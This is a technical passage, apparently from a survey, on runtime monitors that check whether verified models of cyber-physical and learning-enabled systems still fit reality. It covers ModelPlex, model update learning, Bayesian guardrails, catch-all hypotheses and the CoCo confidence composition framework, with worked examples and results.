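The model monitor can detect a faulty valve, but only after the valve has let in some water. The prediction monitor is meant to leave enough room in the tank for that water. Suppose the real inflow can exceed the chosen one by 0.1 litres per second. An inflow of 1 litre per second passes the controller monitor, but after 2 seconds the tank could contain 100.2 litres, so the prediction monitor rejects it. If the real system can deviate from the model without limit, no margin is large enough. Mitsch and Platzer accept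 that an alarm can then lead only to a best effort.

Engineers already used a similar arrangement called Simplex, in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a complex one. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors differ from Simplex in that they come with proofs of their own correctness and check the physics as well as the controller.

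### What a satisfied monitor proves

Let S be the safety property and J the invariant, and suppose the engineer has proved J → [α]J and J → S. Let ω be the previous state and ν the present one, which must agree on every variable that α doesn't change. The correctness theorem is then

ω satisfies J **and** (ω, ν) ⊨ ⟨α⟩Υ⁺ ⇒ ν satisfies J, and therefore S.

The expression (ω, ν) ⊨ ⟨α⟩Υ⁺ means that the monitor's condition is true with the old values from ω and the new ones from ν. If the invariant held in ω and the model allows the change from ω to ν, the invariant still holds in ν and the system is safe. This is because a satisfied monitor means that at least one run of the model leads from ω to ν, and the safety proof covers every run that starts in ω, including this one.

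In the schema of Li and colleagues, a satisfied monitor therefore confirms part of the assumption that connects the model to the world, but only one step at a time, and the next step may still not fit the model. The theorem also applies only to the measured states, so without a limit on how quickly the real system can change, the tank might overflow and drain again between two measurements. Two more theorems describe when a fallback can still preserve safety after an alarm.

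The arithmetic formula only has to imply ⟨α⟩Υ⁺, so it may be stricter than the original condition. A stricter formula can cause false alarms, but it can't accept a step that the model forbids.

Unlike a predictive check or a betting test, this monitor needs no threshold, because a single forbidden step triggers an alarm. The model determines which steps are forbidden. If the engineer proves safety for any braking rate of 2 m/s² or more, worn brakes that deliver 3 m/s² no longer trigger an alarm, which is correct because the new proof covers them.

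Many physical systems follow differential equations that have no simple solution, so a monitor can't compare a reading with an exact prediction. For these systems, Mitsch and Platzer use the regions that the safety proof relied on. If the proof needed only that the motion stays inside a certain region, the monitor checks only that and ignores deviations that don't matter to the proof.

### Actuator disturbance and sensor error

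The equation x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ would fail at almost every real reading, because no valve or sensor is exact. The 2018 paper therefore extends the method to actuators and sensors with bounded errors.

For actuators, the controller chooses u, but the real effect ũ can be anywhere within a known distance of u. The system usually can't measure ũ directly. A car, for instance, notices wheel slip only through its effect on speed. The monitor therefore checks whether some possible effect explains everything else it has measured:

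⟨α⟩ ∃ũ⁺ Υ⁺.

If the inflow can differ from the chosen 0.8 litres per second by up to 0.1 either way, the tank should contain between 99.05 and 99.35 litres after 1.5 seconds. A reading of 99.2 litres passes, and 99.5 still raises an alarm. The safety proof has to allow for the same disturbance, so the controller must also leave more room below the maximum.

For sensors, suppose that each reading ŷ is within D of the true value y. The monitor accepts two successive readings if some true value near the first could have led to one near the second:

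∃y ∈ [ŷ − D, ŷ + D] ⟨α⟩ ∃y⁺ Υ⁺.

The monitor may find a value that explains the readings but isn't the actual one. The engineer therefore has to prove in advance that the controller's decisions are safe for *every* possible true value within D of the reading. At run time, the monitor then only has to find one value that fits. This keeps the computationally demanding reasoning offline, but it requires a more cautious controller, which Mitsch and Platzer leave to others to design. They also assume non-faulty sensors, whose readings are never off by more than D.

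### Undetected drift in the aircraft example

Allowing for sensor error creates a new way for a wrong model to go undetected. In Mitsch and Platzer's example, an aircraft has to avoid an intruder that flies in a straight line. The aircraft can fly straight on or circle until the intruder has passed, and the safe choice depends on the intruder's speed. The model assumes this speed is constant. The true speed is 0.5, and the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1.

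Correct readings therefore fall between 0.4 and 0.6, so two of them can differ by as much as 0.2. A monitor that compares each reading only with the previous one must accept any change of up to 0.2. From time 0 to time 5, the readings vary around the true speed. At times 6 and 7 the speed drifts, but each change is small enough to pass. The monitor raises an alarm only at time 8, when a single change exceeds 0.2.

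A monitor that combines the bounds from all past readings detects the drift. Suppose the first two readings are 0.42 and 0.58. The first puts the true speed between 0.32 and 0.52, and the second between 0.48 and 0.68. If the speed is constant, it must be between 0.48 and 0.52, so every later reading should fall between 0.38 and 0.62. If the next three readings are 0.70, 0.85 and 1.10, the history-based monitor rejects 0.70 immediately. The pairwise monitor accepts 0.70 and 0.85, because the changes are only 0.12 and 0.15, and raises an alarm at 1.10.

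The monitor doesn't have to store all the readings. It keeps two numbers, l and u, such that the true speed lies between v̂ + l and v̂ + u, where v̂ is the latest reading. If v̂₀, l₀ and u₀ are the previous values, the update is

l = max(−D, v̂₀ − v̂ + l₀), u = min(D, v̂₀ − v̂ + u₀).

If l ever exceeds u, no constant speed is consistent with the readings. For a quantity that changes in the model, the update also includes its predicted change.

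Mitsch and Platzer calculate how much drift the pairwise monitor can miss. After n accepted steps, the true value can differ from the model's prediction by up to

2D(n + 1).

The reading can move by 2D at each step, or 2Dn over n steps, and the true value can differ from the reading by D at the start and D at the end, so the total undetected error can reach 2D(n + 1). With D = 0.1, the error after nine steps can be as large as 2.0, four times the intruder's original speed. To stay safe despite this error, a controller would need an ever larger margin and would soon be unable to move.

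The history-based monitor can also miss some drift. It raises no alarm as long as all the readings are within D of one common speed. Each true speed is within D of its reading, so the intruder's speed could change by up to 4D, or 0.4, without an alarm. But this limit stays the same however long the flight lasts.

### Size, speed and accuracy of the monitors

Mitsch and Platzer generated monitors for three versions of each of several existing models, namely the original, one with actuator disturbance and one with sensor error. The table shows four of the versions with sensor error. Size is the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, first in the formula that still contains "there is a true value" and then in the final formula.

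| Model | Size before | Final size | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 35 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Train control | 137 | 206 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Aircraft | 102 | 169 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Ground robot | 513 | 10,980 | not simulated | not simulated |

Checking the proof and generating the monitor took about 4 seconds for the water tank, 11 seconds for the train and 32 minutes for the robot, all before the system operates. The robot's formula is so long partly because its simplification was cut off after two minutes, but a modern processor can evaluate even 10,980 operators in well under a millisecond.

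In this table, precision and recall are calculated for steps without an alarm, rather than for alarms as is usual. Precision is the share of steps without an alarm that were harmless. Recall is the share of harmless steps on which the monitor raised no alarm, so the aircraft monitor raised a false alarm on 19% of harmless steps. If false alarms were independent, about 96% of flights with 15 harmless steps would have at least one. The aircraft figures come from only 5 simulated runs of 15 steps each, while the others come from 100 runs of 50 steps each.

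Neither figure measures the share of real deviations that the monitor detected. If 6% of steps deviated from the model, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 1. Mitsch and Platzer generated the test data by simulating the models and adding random errors. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every simulated step correctly. This is good evidence that the synthesis works, but not that the models describe real trains or aircraft.

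A correct formula can still fail as a program, because computers round numbers. If rounding makes a level of 100.0001 litres look like 100, a monitor could accept a step that the formula rejects. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes work on VeriPhy, which turns verified models into executable code. VeriPhy uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, along with proofs of that arithmetic in a second theorem prover.

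### Monitoring an assumption directly

An engineer who already knows which assumption is fragile can monitor it without ModelPlex. Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, used a model checker to verify that a delivery robot never drives into a moving obstacle. The robot brakes when the obstacle is closer than

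robot's braking distance + (assumed maximum obstacle speed × braking time) + buffer.

In an example from Aniculaesei and colleagues, the assumption is that obstacles never move faster than 0.2. If the monitor observes one moving at 0.25, it signals the robot to enter a safe state. Such a monitor is simple, and its alarms are easy to understand. However, Aniculaesei and colleagues chose the buffer size by experiment, and a monitor that watches only obstacle speed would not detect that the robot's own brakes had weakened.

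Software has a further difficulty, because a program may see its inputs only after other code has altered them. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, study components with a contract of the form "if the environment satisfies A, the component guarantees G". They add a monitor that should raise an alarm if A fails. Their example calculates the length of a journey from GPS data, in which each line contains a time, a latitude and a longitude. They wrote the calculator in two ways and considered two changes to the data:

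| Change in the data | Version that reads one number at a time | Version that reads one line at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Each line also contains an altitude | Misreads altitudes as times and times as latitudes; the monitor is likely to raise repeated alarms | Ignores the altitude and works correctly |
| The line breaks disappear | Works correctly | Reads only the first point and gives a wrong distance without an alarm |

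The monitor doesn't detect the missing line breaks because the input library reads all the data as one line and passes on a valid first point. Sokolsky and colleagues therefore add a second proof, which includes the effects of the library and shows that valid data never trigger the monitor. Both versions pass this proof, but as the missing line breaks demonstrate, it doesn't show that invalid data trigger the monitor. ModelPlex proves the opposite direction, that a satisfied monitor implies safety, which is more important for a safety alarm. In the GPS example, a count of the points at the end of the data would let the monitor detect that some were missing.

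### Monitoring with missing readings

Sometimes a reading doesn't arrive. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) gives the example of a processor whose total load over the last three readings must not exceed 15. The first reading is missing, but it is known to be between 1 and 5. The next three are 4, 5 and 7.

One common method stores a range for the running total. After the third reading, the total is between 10 and 14. To update it, the monitor adds 7 and subtracts the missing first reading, which gives a range from 12 to 20, so it can't determine whether the limit has been exceeded. A *symbolic monitor* instead calls the missing reading x. The total after three readings is x + 9, and the next total is x + 9 + 7 − x = 16, so the limit has been exceeded whatever x was.

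The symbolic monitor works because it records that the same unknown number appears twice. In tests on heart recordings, monitors based on ranges could not recover after even a short gap in the data, but the symbolic monitor could. However, its formulas can grow with the length of the record. Kallwies and colleagues prove that a fixed amount of memory is enough for purely logical conditions and for purely linear arithmetic, but not for every combination of the two.

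These monitors also treat uncertainty differently from ModelPlex. A ModelPlex monitor accepts a step if *some* possible true value explains it, and an earlier proof shows that this is safe. A symbolic monitor reports a condition as true or false only if the result is the same for *every* possible true value, and otherwise reports the result as inconclusive. In a safety system, someone has to decide whether an inconclusive result should count as an alarm.

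### Monitors for learned components

Recent work applies these methods to neural networks, which are usually too complicated to verify in the same way as a small controller. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved a model of highway driving safe for journeys of any length, with reaction times and braking force that vary within bounds. From this proof they derived a condition on the actions of a network that chooses between braking, accelerating and doing neither. The same condition has three uses:

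- **Monitoring.** If the network's action violates the condition, a fallback controller replaces it.
- **Shielding.** The system goes through the network's possible actions and takes the most probable one that satisfies the condition. This interferes less with the network than replacing its decision entirely.
- **Verification.** Before deployment, a program searches for any situation covered by the proof in which the network would violate the condition. Finding none amounts to a proof that the controller monitor will never raise an alarm.

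The search on one trained network took 3.6 hours and found many unsafe situations, 538 of which led to crashes in the simulator's default environment. The three uses are complementary because a network that fails verification can still drive with a monitor or a shield.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) also extracts shields for learning agents from verified controllers. One of its examples is a train that must stop before the end of its assigned track section.

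In other systems, developers train a controller together with a *certificate*, a neural network that proves the controller safe if the network meets certain conditions in every relevant state. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that checks these conditions during operation. It observes the current state, computes a region that contains every state the system could reach next, and verifies the certificate only there. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, the monitor detected violations with little extra computation. This method replaces one very large proof with many small ones, but if the monitor computes the reachable region from a wrong model of the satellite, it may check the wrong states.

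All these monitors need quantities such as speeds and distances, which a system with cameras has to infer from images. Zheng and colleagues suggest using large AI models to convert sensor data into an explicit description of objects and their relations, which monitors and planners could then use. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test such a system. They acknowledge that errors in perception would carry over into the description.

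The highway study also shows what can happen when a strict model monitor runs in an environment that differs from the model. In the simulator's default configuration, the "brake" action only lowered a target speed, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would lower its target to 15 and accelerate. Prebet and colleagues trained a new network with actions that matched the written specification, but they found other differences between the simulator and their model. In early experiments, the model monitor would have rejected most situations, so the shield, which was designed to work only while the model fitted, would have been switched off most of the time.

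They therefore relaxed the model monitor and checked only whether the current state satisfied the invariant. This kept the shield active but lost the early warning a model monitor is meant to provide. As with the worn brakes, the invariant can hold for several seconds after the model has failed. The alternatives are to revise the model and repeat the proof, or to verify several models and monitor which still fits.

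## Keeping several models and noticing when none fits

An engineer who isn't sure how well the brakes work can verify the vehicle under several braking models and allow only actions that are safe under all of them. As observations rule out some of the models, the vehicle is allowed more actions. In the Bayesian version, each model has a weight, and the guardrail uses the most pessimistic model that is still plausible. Both methods assume one of the models is right, and they behave very differently when none is.

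### Model update learning

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, combine several verified models with a program that learns by trial and error. They call the method *model update learning*. Each model in a finite starting set has a safety proof, with a ModelPlex controller monitor and model monitor. At every step, the program does three things:

1. It removes each model whose model monitor rejects the latest change of state.
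2. It lists the actions that the controller monitors of all the remaining models accept.
3. It lets the learning algorithm choose an action from this list.

Suppose one model predicts that a vehicle's brakes can slow it at between 5 and 6 m/s², and another predicts between 3 and 4. At 20 m/s, the vehicle needs up to 40 metres to stop under the first model and up to about 67 under the second, so it must start braking 67 metres before an obstacle while the program keeps both models. If a short test of the brakes gives 5.4 m/s², the program removes the second model, and the vehicle may wait until 40 metres. But if the second model had predicted "at least 3", the test result would also have fit it. No result above 3 could have ruled that model out, so the vehicle would still have had to start braking at 67 metres.

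Engineers can produce the set of models from one verified model by applying updates that change the model and its proof together. One update in Fulton and Platzer's library adds a disturbance to the equations of motion and adjusts the controller to match. Another replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle. A third learns linear equations from recorded data, then constructs a controller and a proof for them.

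The safety theorem guarantees that the system never enters an unsafe state if the starting set contains an *accurate* model. An accurate model has a valid safety proof, and its physics covers whatever the real environment does after any action the model allows. The proof of the theorem is that observations never contradict the accurate model, so the program never removes it. Every action the program takes is therefore safe under that model, even though the program hasn't identified which model is accurate.

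The theorem also assumes that some action is always acceptable under every remaining model. This assumption can fail if, for example, one model requires the vehicle to brake for a car ahead and another requires it to accelerate away from a car behind.

A second result is that the program can eventually eliminate every false model, leaving only the accurate one. This works if, in every state, each false model has an action that would expose it and is safe under all the models, and the program keeps trying such actions. One example is testing the brakes long before an obstacle.

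Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control that follows another car. An unknown factor, chosen at random for each episode, multiplied the acceleration that the controller requested. Over 1,000 training episodes, model update learning had no crashes, while an earlier method by the same researchers had 204. It also earned more reward. In a second simulation, a car crossed an intersection and then passed a pedestrian who might step into the road. The program restored the full set of models when the car moved from the first task to the second.

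These experiments tested how to act safely when the set contains the true model. They support the theorem, but they don't show what happens when the true model is missing.

### An empty set permits every action

In symbols, the program permits the actions

{a ∈ A : for every m in M, m accepts a in the current state},

where A contains all the actions and M the remaining models. If M is empty, there is no model left to reject anything, so the condition is true of every action. Suppose the vehicle has kept only the model with braking between 5 and 6 m/s², and then reaches ice and measures 2 m/s². The program removes its last model, and at the next step it would permit full acceleration towards the obstacle.

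Fulton and Platzer's algorithm doesn't check whether M is empty, because under the theorem's assumptions the accurate model always remains. In a real vehicle, the program needs an extra rule that raises an alarm and switches to a fallback when M is empty. An empty M is direct evidence that every model the engineer verified was wrong at some point.

The set can also become empty when each model was right for only part of the journey. If the brakes deliver 5.4 m/s² at first but overheat and drop to 3.5, the program has already removed the model that now fits. Restoring removed models would help only if the program had a signal for when to do it.

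The set of models can also become empty too late to serve as a warning, for instance if the vehicle doesn't brake on the ice until it can no longer stop in time. Adding a model that allows any behaviour would keep the set from ever becoming empty, but no action is provably safe under such a model, so the program would have no permitted actions.

### A bound from cautious theories

The Bayesian version never has to remove a theory completely. Bengio and colleagues (2024) rank the theories by posterior probability and keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The guardrail uses the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts.

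Let Z be the observations so far, x a proposed action in its context, and H the event that harm occurs. Let i* be the true theory, P(i*) its prior probability, and I_α the set of theories that the rule keeps. If α < δP(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(H | Z, i*, x) ≤ max over i in I_α of P(H | Z, i, x)

at every time and for every action. The left side is the real risk, which nobody knows, and the right side is a number that the guardrail can in principle compute.

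Suppose the engineer adds clear ice to her two theories of the road, and the posterior is as follows:

| Theory | Posterior | Posterior divided by running total | Predicted risk of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| Wet | 0.08 | 0.08 | 50% |
| Ice | 0.02 | 0.02 | 100% |

The ordinary average gives a risk of about 6%. With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and reports 50%. With α = 0.01, it also keeps the ice theory and reports 100%.

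The bound follows from Ville's inequality, which also limits false alarms in the betting tests. If the true theory i* generated the data, the expected value of 1/P(i* | Z) never increases. The probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is therefore at most δ. For example, if ice has a prior of 0.05 and δ is 0.01, the posterior for ice on an icy road has at least a 99% chance of never falling below 0.0005. The observations don't have to be independent, so the bound still holds when the system's own actions affect them.

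To choose α, however, the designer needs a lower limit on the prior probability of a theory she can't identify. If the prior halves with each extra bit of a theory's length, a 100-bit theory has a prior of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and 99% confidence would require an α below 8 × 10⁻³³. An α that small could keep an enormous number of theories, some of which might predict harm from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, along with the difficulty of finding the most cautious theory quickly enough.

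The simulation with exploding rewards shows the same trade-off. There were 1,024 possible reward rules with equal prior probability, so 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005. The guardrail blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, and the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail blocked very little and the agent died often. At values in between, this guardrail did about as well as the one that averages over theories, and sometimes worse on both deaths and reward.

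In a separate test without blocking, the cautious estimate exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees when α was large. This good overall result came from the less dangerous options. At the same values of α, the estimate was usually too low for options that had a 50% chance of causing harm.

### When the true theory is missing

If the true theory has a prior of zero, no positive α satisfies α < δP(i*), so the bound no longer applies. The guardrail's output doesn't reveal this. The set I_α always contains at least the top-ranked theory, so unlike Fulton and Platzer's set, it can never be empty.

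For example, if the engineer leaves ice out of the table, dry-looking frames from an icy road eventually remove wet from the set, and even the "cautious" estimate falls to 0.1%.

When observations are independent, the posterior tends towards the theories closest to the truth. Bengio and colleagues note that their convergence result can be restated for those theories, but this doesn't restore the safety bound, because closeness depends on how well a theory predicts the observations as a whole. A theory that assumes the road is dry may predict camera frames of clear ice perfectly and still be wrong about whether the vehicle will stop.

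If two false theories are equally close to the truth, chance decides which one the posterior favours, and the posterior may never settle. In an example in the 2024 paper, each theory's posterior probability comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. If one of the theories predicted more harm, it could keep dropping out of the cautious set and returning by chance.

### Realizability in the Scientist AI proposal

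In the 2025 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues' main defence against a missing theory is to consider a vast range of theories. They put no limit on a theory's length, but give longer theories less weight. They write that it is still an open question whether the Bayesian formalism is agnostic enough about the choice of theories, citing work on imprecise probability.

They also acknowledge that a theory can be missing in practice even if the prior includes it. The network that proposes theories can check how well any given theory does, but it has no information about where to find the good ones. They compare it to a visually impaired person trying to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Including all existing scientific theories would help, but they say that ensuring no valid theory is missed would take more computation than is feasible.

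The July 2026 version from LawZero, Bengio's organisation, explicitly requires realizability, meaning that at least one causal model must be *correct*. A model is correct if conditioning the prior on it gives the true distribution P*. Bengio and colleagues support this requirement by pointing out that their models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. By the Church-Turing thesis, which says that a computer can carry out any procedure with explicit rules, this language should be able to express every known scientific model.

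This is a good reason to expect fewer missing theories than in a model with two kinds of road. But known scientific models are approximations, and being able to write them as programs doesn't show that any program matches the world exactly. The 2026 paper also requires every future event to follow a causal mechanism that governs some past event. This seems reasonable for the laws of physics but is less obvious for human institutions or new technology, unless the mechanisms are so fundamental that they are hard to use for prediction.

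Even a correct theory may take a long time to gain much weight. If it is 1,000 bits longer than a false rival, it starts with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less weight. If each observation then raises the natural logarithm of their weight ratio by 0.01 in its favour, it needs about 69,000 observations to match the rival's weight. Observations that both theories predict equally well don't help, so a summer of dry roads can't raise the weight of a correct theory of ice relative to a rival that leaves ice out.

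### A catch-all hypothesis

Another option is to add the hypothesis that none of the others is true, which philosophers of science call a *catch-all hypothesis*. But Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under every hypothesis, and "none of the others is true" doesn't imply one.

Suppose the engineer gives the catch-all a prior of 1% and spreads its prediction evenly over 100 possible braking readings. The vehicle then measures 1 m/s², which has a probability of about one in a million on either a dry or a wet road. The reading's probability under the catch-all is 1 in 100, so the catch-all's posterior jumps from 1% to about 99%. But if an observation combines several sensors and has a million possible values, an even spread gives each value a probability of one in a million. If the observation's probability under the listed theories is also one in a million, the catch-all stays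 at about 1%.

The catch-all also loses weight while the other theories predict well. If they give each ordinary reading a probability of 0.1 and the catch-all gives it 0.01, six ordinary readings reduce the catch-all's odds by a factor of a million. After that, two readings of 1 m/s² would bring it back only to about even odds. The designer can prevent this by setting a minimum weight for the catch-all, but must then justify that minimum.

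A guardrail would also need a probability of harm for the case where the catch-all is true. If the designer assumes that harm is certain, a 1% threshold blocks every action as soon as the catch-all's posterior exceeds 1%. If she assumes a low risk, the vehicle may continue as if it were safe even when none of its specific models fits. It therefore seems better to treat a high posterior for the catch-all as an alarm than to average an assumed probability of harm with the other models' forecasts.

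### A flexible alternative

A *flexible alternative* avoids some of these problems by learning its predictions from the data. Suppose the engineer in the earlier sensor example, with 400 detections in 1,000 trials, adds a model that initially treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The data are about 6 × 10³³ times more probable under this model than under the rate of 0.6. Even with a prior of 1%, the new model would end up with practically all the posterior probability.

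The flexible model also loses little when one of the original theories is right. If the true rate were 0.6 and the sensor detected 600 obstacles, the data would favour 0.6 over the flexible model by a factor of only about 26. They would favour 0.6 over a catch-all with a fixed prediction of one half by a factor of several hundred million.

The ratio of the two models' probabilities for the data equals the wealth of a bettor who uses the flexible model's forecasts. The engineer can therefore use the same alarm thresholds, and she will miss the same faults as that bettor. When the data favor the flexible model, it becomes the new explanation, but it may be wrong too, so the engineer should investigate and run predictive checks on it before relying on its estimate of harm.

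### Sets of probabilities

*Imprecise probability* uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. If the engineer can't justify a prior of exactly 0.8 for a dry road, she can consider every prior from 0.5 to 0.9. After one dry-looking frame, the predicted risk of waiting until 40 metres ranges from about 0.6% to 4.6%. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would use the upper end and reject the plan.

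This set expresses doubt about the prior, but every distribution in it still gives ice a probability of zero. To allow for missing theories, statisticians sometimes use a *contamination model*, which contains every distribution of the form

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the original model, ε is a small number, and Q can be any distribution at all. This avoids having to choose a likelihood for "something else", because the set contains every possible choice. The designer still has to choose ε, though.

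The range widens automatically when the model predicts badly. For example, suppose ε = 0.001 and the model puts the risk at 0.2% after some observation. If the model gave that observation a probability of one half, the upper limit on the risk is 0.4%. If it gave the observation a probability of one in a million, the upper limit is 99.9%, because Q might be a distribution that predicts exactly this observation followed by a collision.

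It also widens when nothing is wrong. Any particular sequence of 20 frames that each had a probability of one half has a probability of about one in a million, so the upper limit would again be 99.9%. To get useful answers over a long journey, the designer has to restrict Q by making another assumption about the world, such as a limit on how far it can depart from the model at each step.

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory of learning and decision-making in which each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and may describe only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis could set a minimum braking rate of 2 m/s² and leave the weather open. The agent chooses the plan with the best expected result in the worst case its hypotheses allow. The true process only has to lie inside one of the sets, which is easier to satisfy than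 having its exact distribution among the hypotheses.

A set of this kind resembles the nondeterministic models used in safety proofs and involves the same compromise between covering the truth and permitting useful plans. Every hypothesis in the set can still be wrong. If the braking rate is at least 2 m/s² under every hypothesis and the vehicle measures 1 m/s², no hypothesis remains, so the designer must decide in advance what the vehicle will do in that case.

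## Combining monitors and acting on an alarm

If a vehicle measures braking of 1 m/s² and all its models predict at least 2, it should clearly raise an alarm. Most evidence about assumptions is weaker. For example, the camera image may be slightly blurred, the last braking a little weak, and the distance reading probably correct. The vehicle has to use all of this evidence to make one decision about whether to carry on or switch to its *fallback*, the simpler, trusted behaviour that takes over after an alarm.

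### One confidence from several monitors

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, propose a framework called CoCo that turns partial evidence into a single probability. It has three steps:

1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write a logical formula over them that is sufficient for safety.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds, and calibrate the monitor on recorded data.
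3. Combine the estimates with a function that suits the formula.

The result estimates the probability that the safety proof currently applies. The system may stay safe even when the proof doesn't apply, so this is a cautious estimate of safety.

The formula can leave out assumptions that don't matter at the moment, since requiring them would lower the confidence unnecessarily. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues give the example of an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof depends on the vehicle not having missed an obstacle if it detects none, and on the obstacle being real and its measured distance roughly correct if it detects one. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the conditions on missed and false detections, but the explanation beside it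 matches the description here.)

A monitor has *calibrated confidence* if the assumption holds in 90% of the cases where the monitor's output is 0.9, and likewise for every other output. Let M be the output and A the event that the assumption holds. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the output and the true frequency:

ECE = E[ |P(A | M) − M| ].

Overconfidence is more dangerous than excessive doubt, so Ruchkin and colleagues also define the *conservative calibration error*, the largest amount by which the monitor overstates the probability:

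CCE = max over p of [ p − P(A | M = p) ].

Suppose a monitor outputs 0.6 half the time and 0.9 the other half. If the assumption holds in 70% of the 0.6 cases and 80% of the 0.9 cases, the ECE and CCE are both 0.1. If it instead holds in all of the 0.9 cases and still 70% of the 0.6 cases, the ECE is still 0.1, but the CCE is −0.1 because the monitor never overstates the probability.

Platt scaling calibrates a monitor by stretching and shifting the log odds of its output to fit recorded cases. A weight λ sets how heavily the fit penalises overconfidence, with 0.5 as the neutral value. The calibration may not hold on a kind of road that the recorded cases don't include, where an output of 0.9 could correspond to almost any true frequency.

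### Three assumptions at 0.95

Suppose a proof needs three assumptions, each with a calibrated confidence of 0.95. If they are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.95³ ≈ 0.857. If they may depend on one another, the probability can range from 0.85 (if no two ever fail together, so the three 5% risks add up) to 0.95 (if all three always fail together).

When several assumptions must all hold, multiplying their probabilities therefore gives a result close to the worst case. If the failures share a cause, the product is too pessimistic. Ruchkin and colleagues write that independence is a conservative assumption unless the failures share a cause, which seems backwards for this case.

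Their warning does apply to backups. If the vehicle needs only one of two sensors to work, assuming that they fail independently makes the confidence too high when both can fail together, as the camera and radar did when they missed the same obstacles.

Ruchkin and colleagues note in the paper on the underwater vehicle that assumptions about the same component are almost always correlated. For example, murky water can make an obstacle detector miss real obstacles, report false ones and misjudge distances. They recommend monitoring such assumptions together, with one probabilistic model for each component.

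### What the bounds require

The CoCo paper proves that the combined confidence is also calibrated for safety itself, up to an error of e₁ + e₂ + e₃, if three conditions hold:

- Real behaviour that the model doesn't include is safe with probability at most e₁.
- Behaviour that the model includes but the assumptions exclude is safe with probability at most e₂.
- The combined monitor has an ECE of at most e₃ as an estimate of whether the assumptions hold.

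If a system usually stays safe when its assumptions fail, low confidence in them is a poor predictor of danger. This is the reason for the requirement that behaviour outside the assumptions is rarely safe, and it means that a very cautious proof can lead to a poor alarm. The bound on overconfidence requires only a valid proof and a combined monitor that doesn't greatly overstate confidence in the assumptions.

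Bounding the combined monitor's error is harder, and Ruchkin and colleagues do so only for two assumptions. Their proofs also require the assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known. If neither monitor's output is ever off by more than 0.05, and the product of the two outputs is 0.9, both assumptions hold with probability at least 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72. Even with perfectly calibrated monitors, the theorem guarantees only 0.81, not the 0.9 that the combined monitor reports, though the true probability may well be higher.

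### The mountain car and the underwater vehicle

They tested CoCo on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. In *mountain car*, a standard exercise, an underpowered car has to climb the opposite slope of a valley to gather enough speed to reach the top of a hill. A run counts as safe if the car gets there within 110 steps. One monitor estimated whether the starting position and sensor noise were in the verified range. The other estimated whether the car's motion fitted the model of the gentler of two possible hills. They did 2,002 runs.

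The underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle's position and heading were in the verified range, and the other estimated whether the vehicle moved as the model predicted. In about a third of the 194 runs, a fin got stuck and limited how sharply the vehicle could turn.

The table shows how well each method predicted safety with neutral calibration. The AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a safe case above an unsafe one.

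| Method | Car: AUROC | Car: ECE | Car: CCE | Underwater: AUROC | Underwater: ECE | Underwater: CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Motion monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
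| Sequential Bayes | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Every combination ranked cases better than either monitor alone. Logistic regression and the Bayesian method had an advantage because they learned from recordings of both monitors together. Multiplying the monitors' outputs requires no such recordings, so different teams can develop their monitors separately.

When the assumptions failed, the mountain car still succeeded 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle 6%, so a broken assumption usually meant failure. For the mountain car, this 18% and the product's error of 0.09 in estimating the assumptions give a bound of 0.27 on the product's error in estimating safety. The measured error was 0.13.

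Raising λ to 0.8 made the product conservative for the underwater vehicle, with a CCE of −0.08, but increased the product's ECE from 0.11 to 0.31. For the mountain car, the CCE hardly changed because the motion monitor became more overconfident in the cases where its confidence was highest. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such confidence as an early warning rather than as the final decision on safety.

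### Setting the threshold

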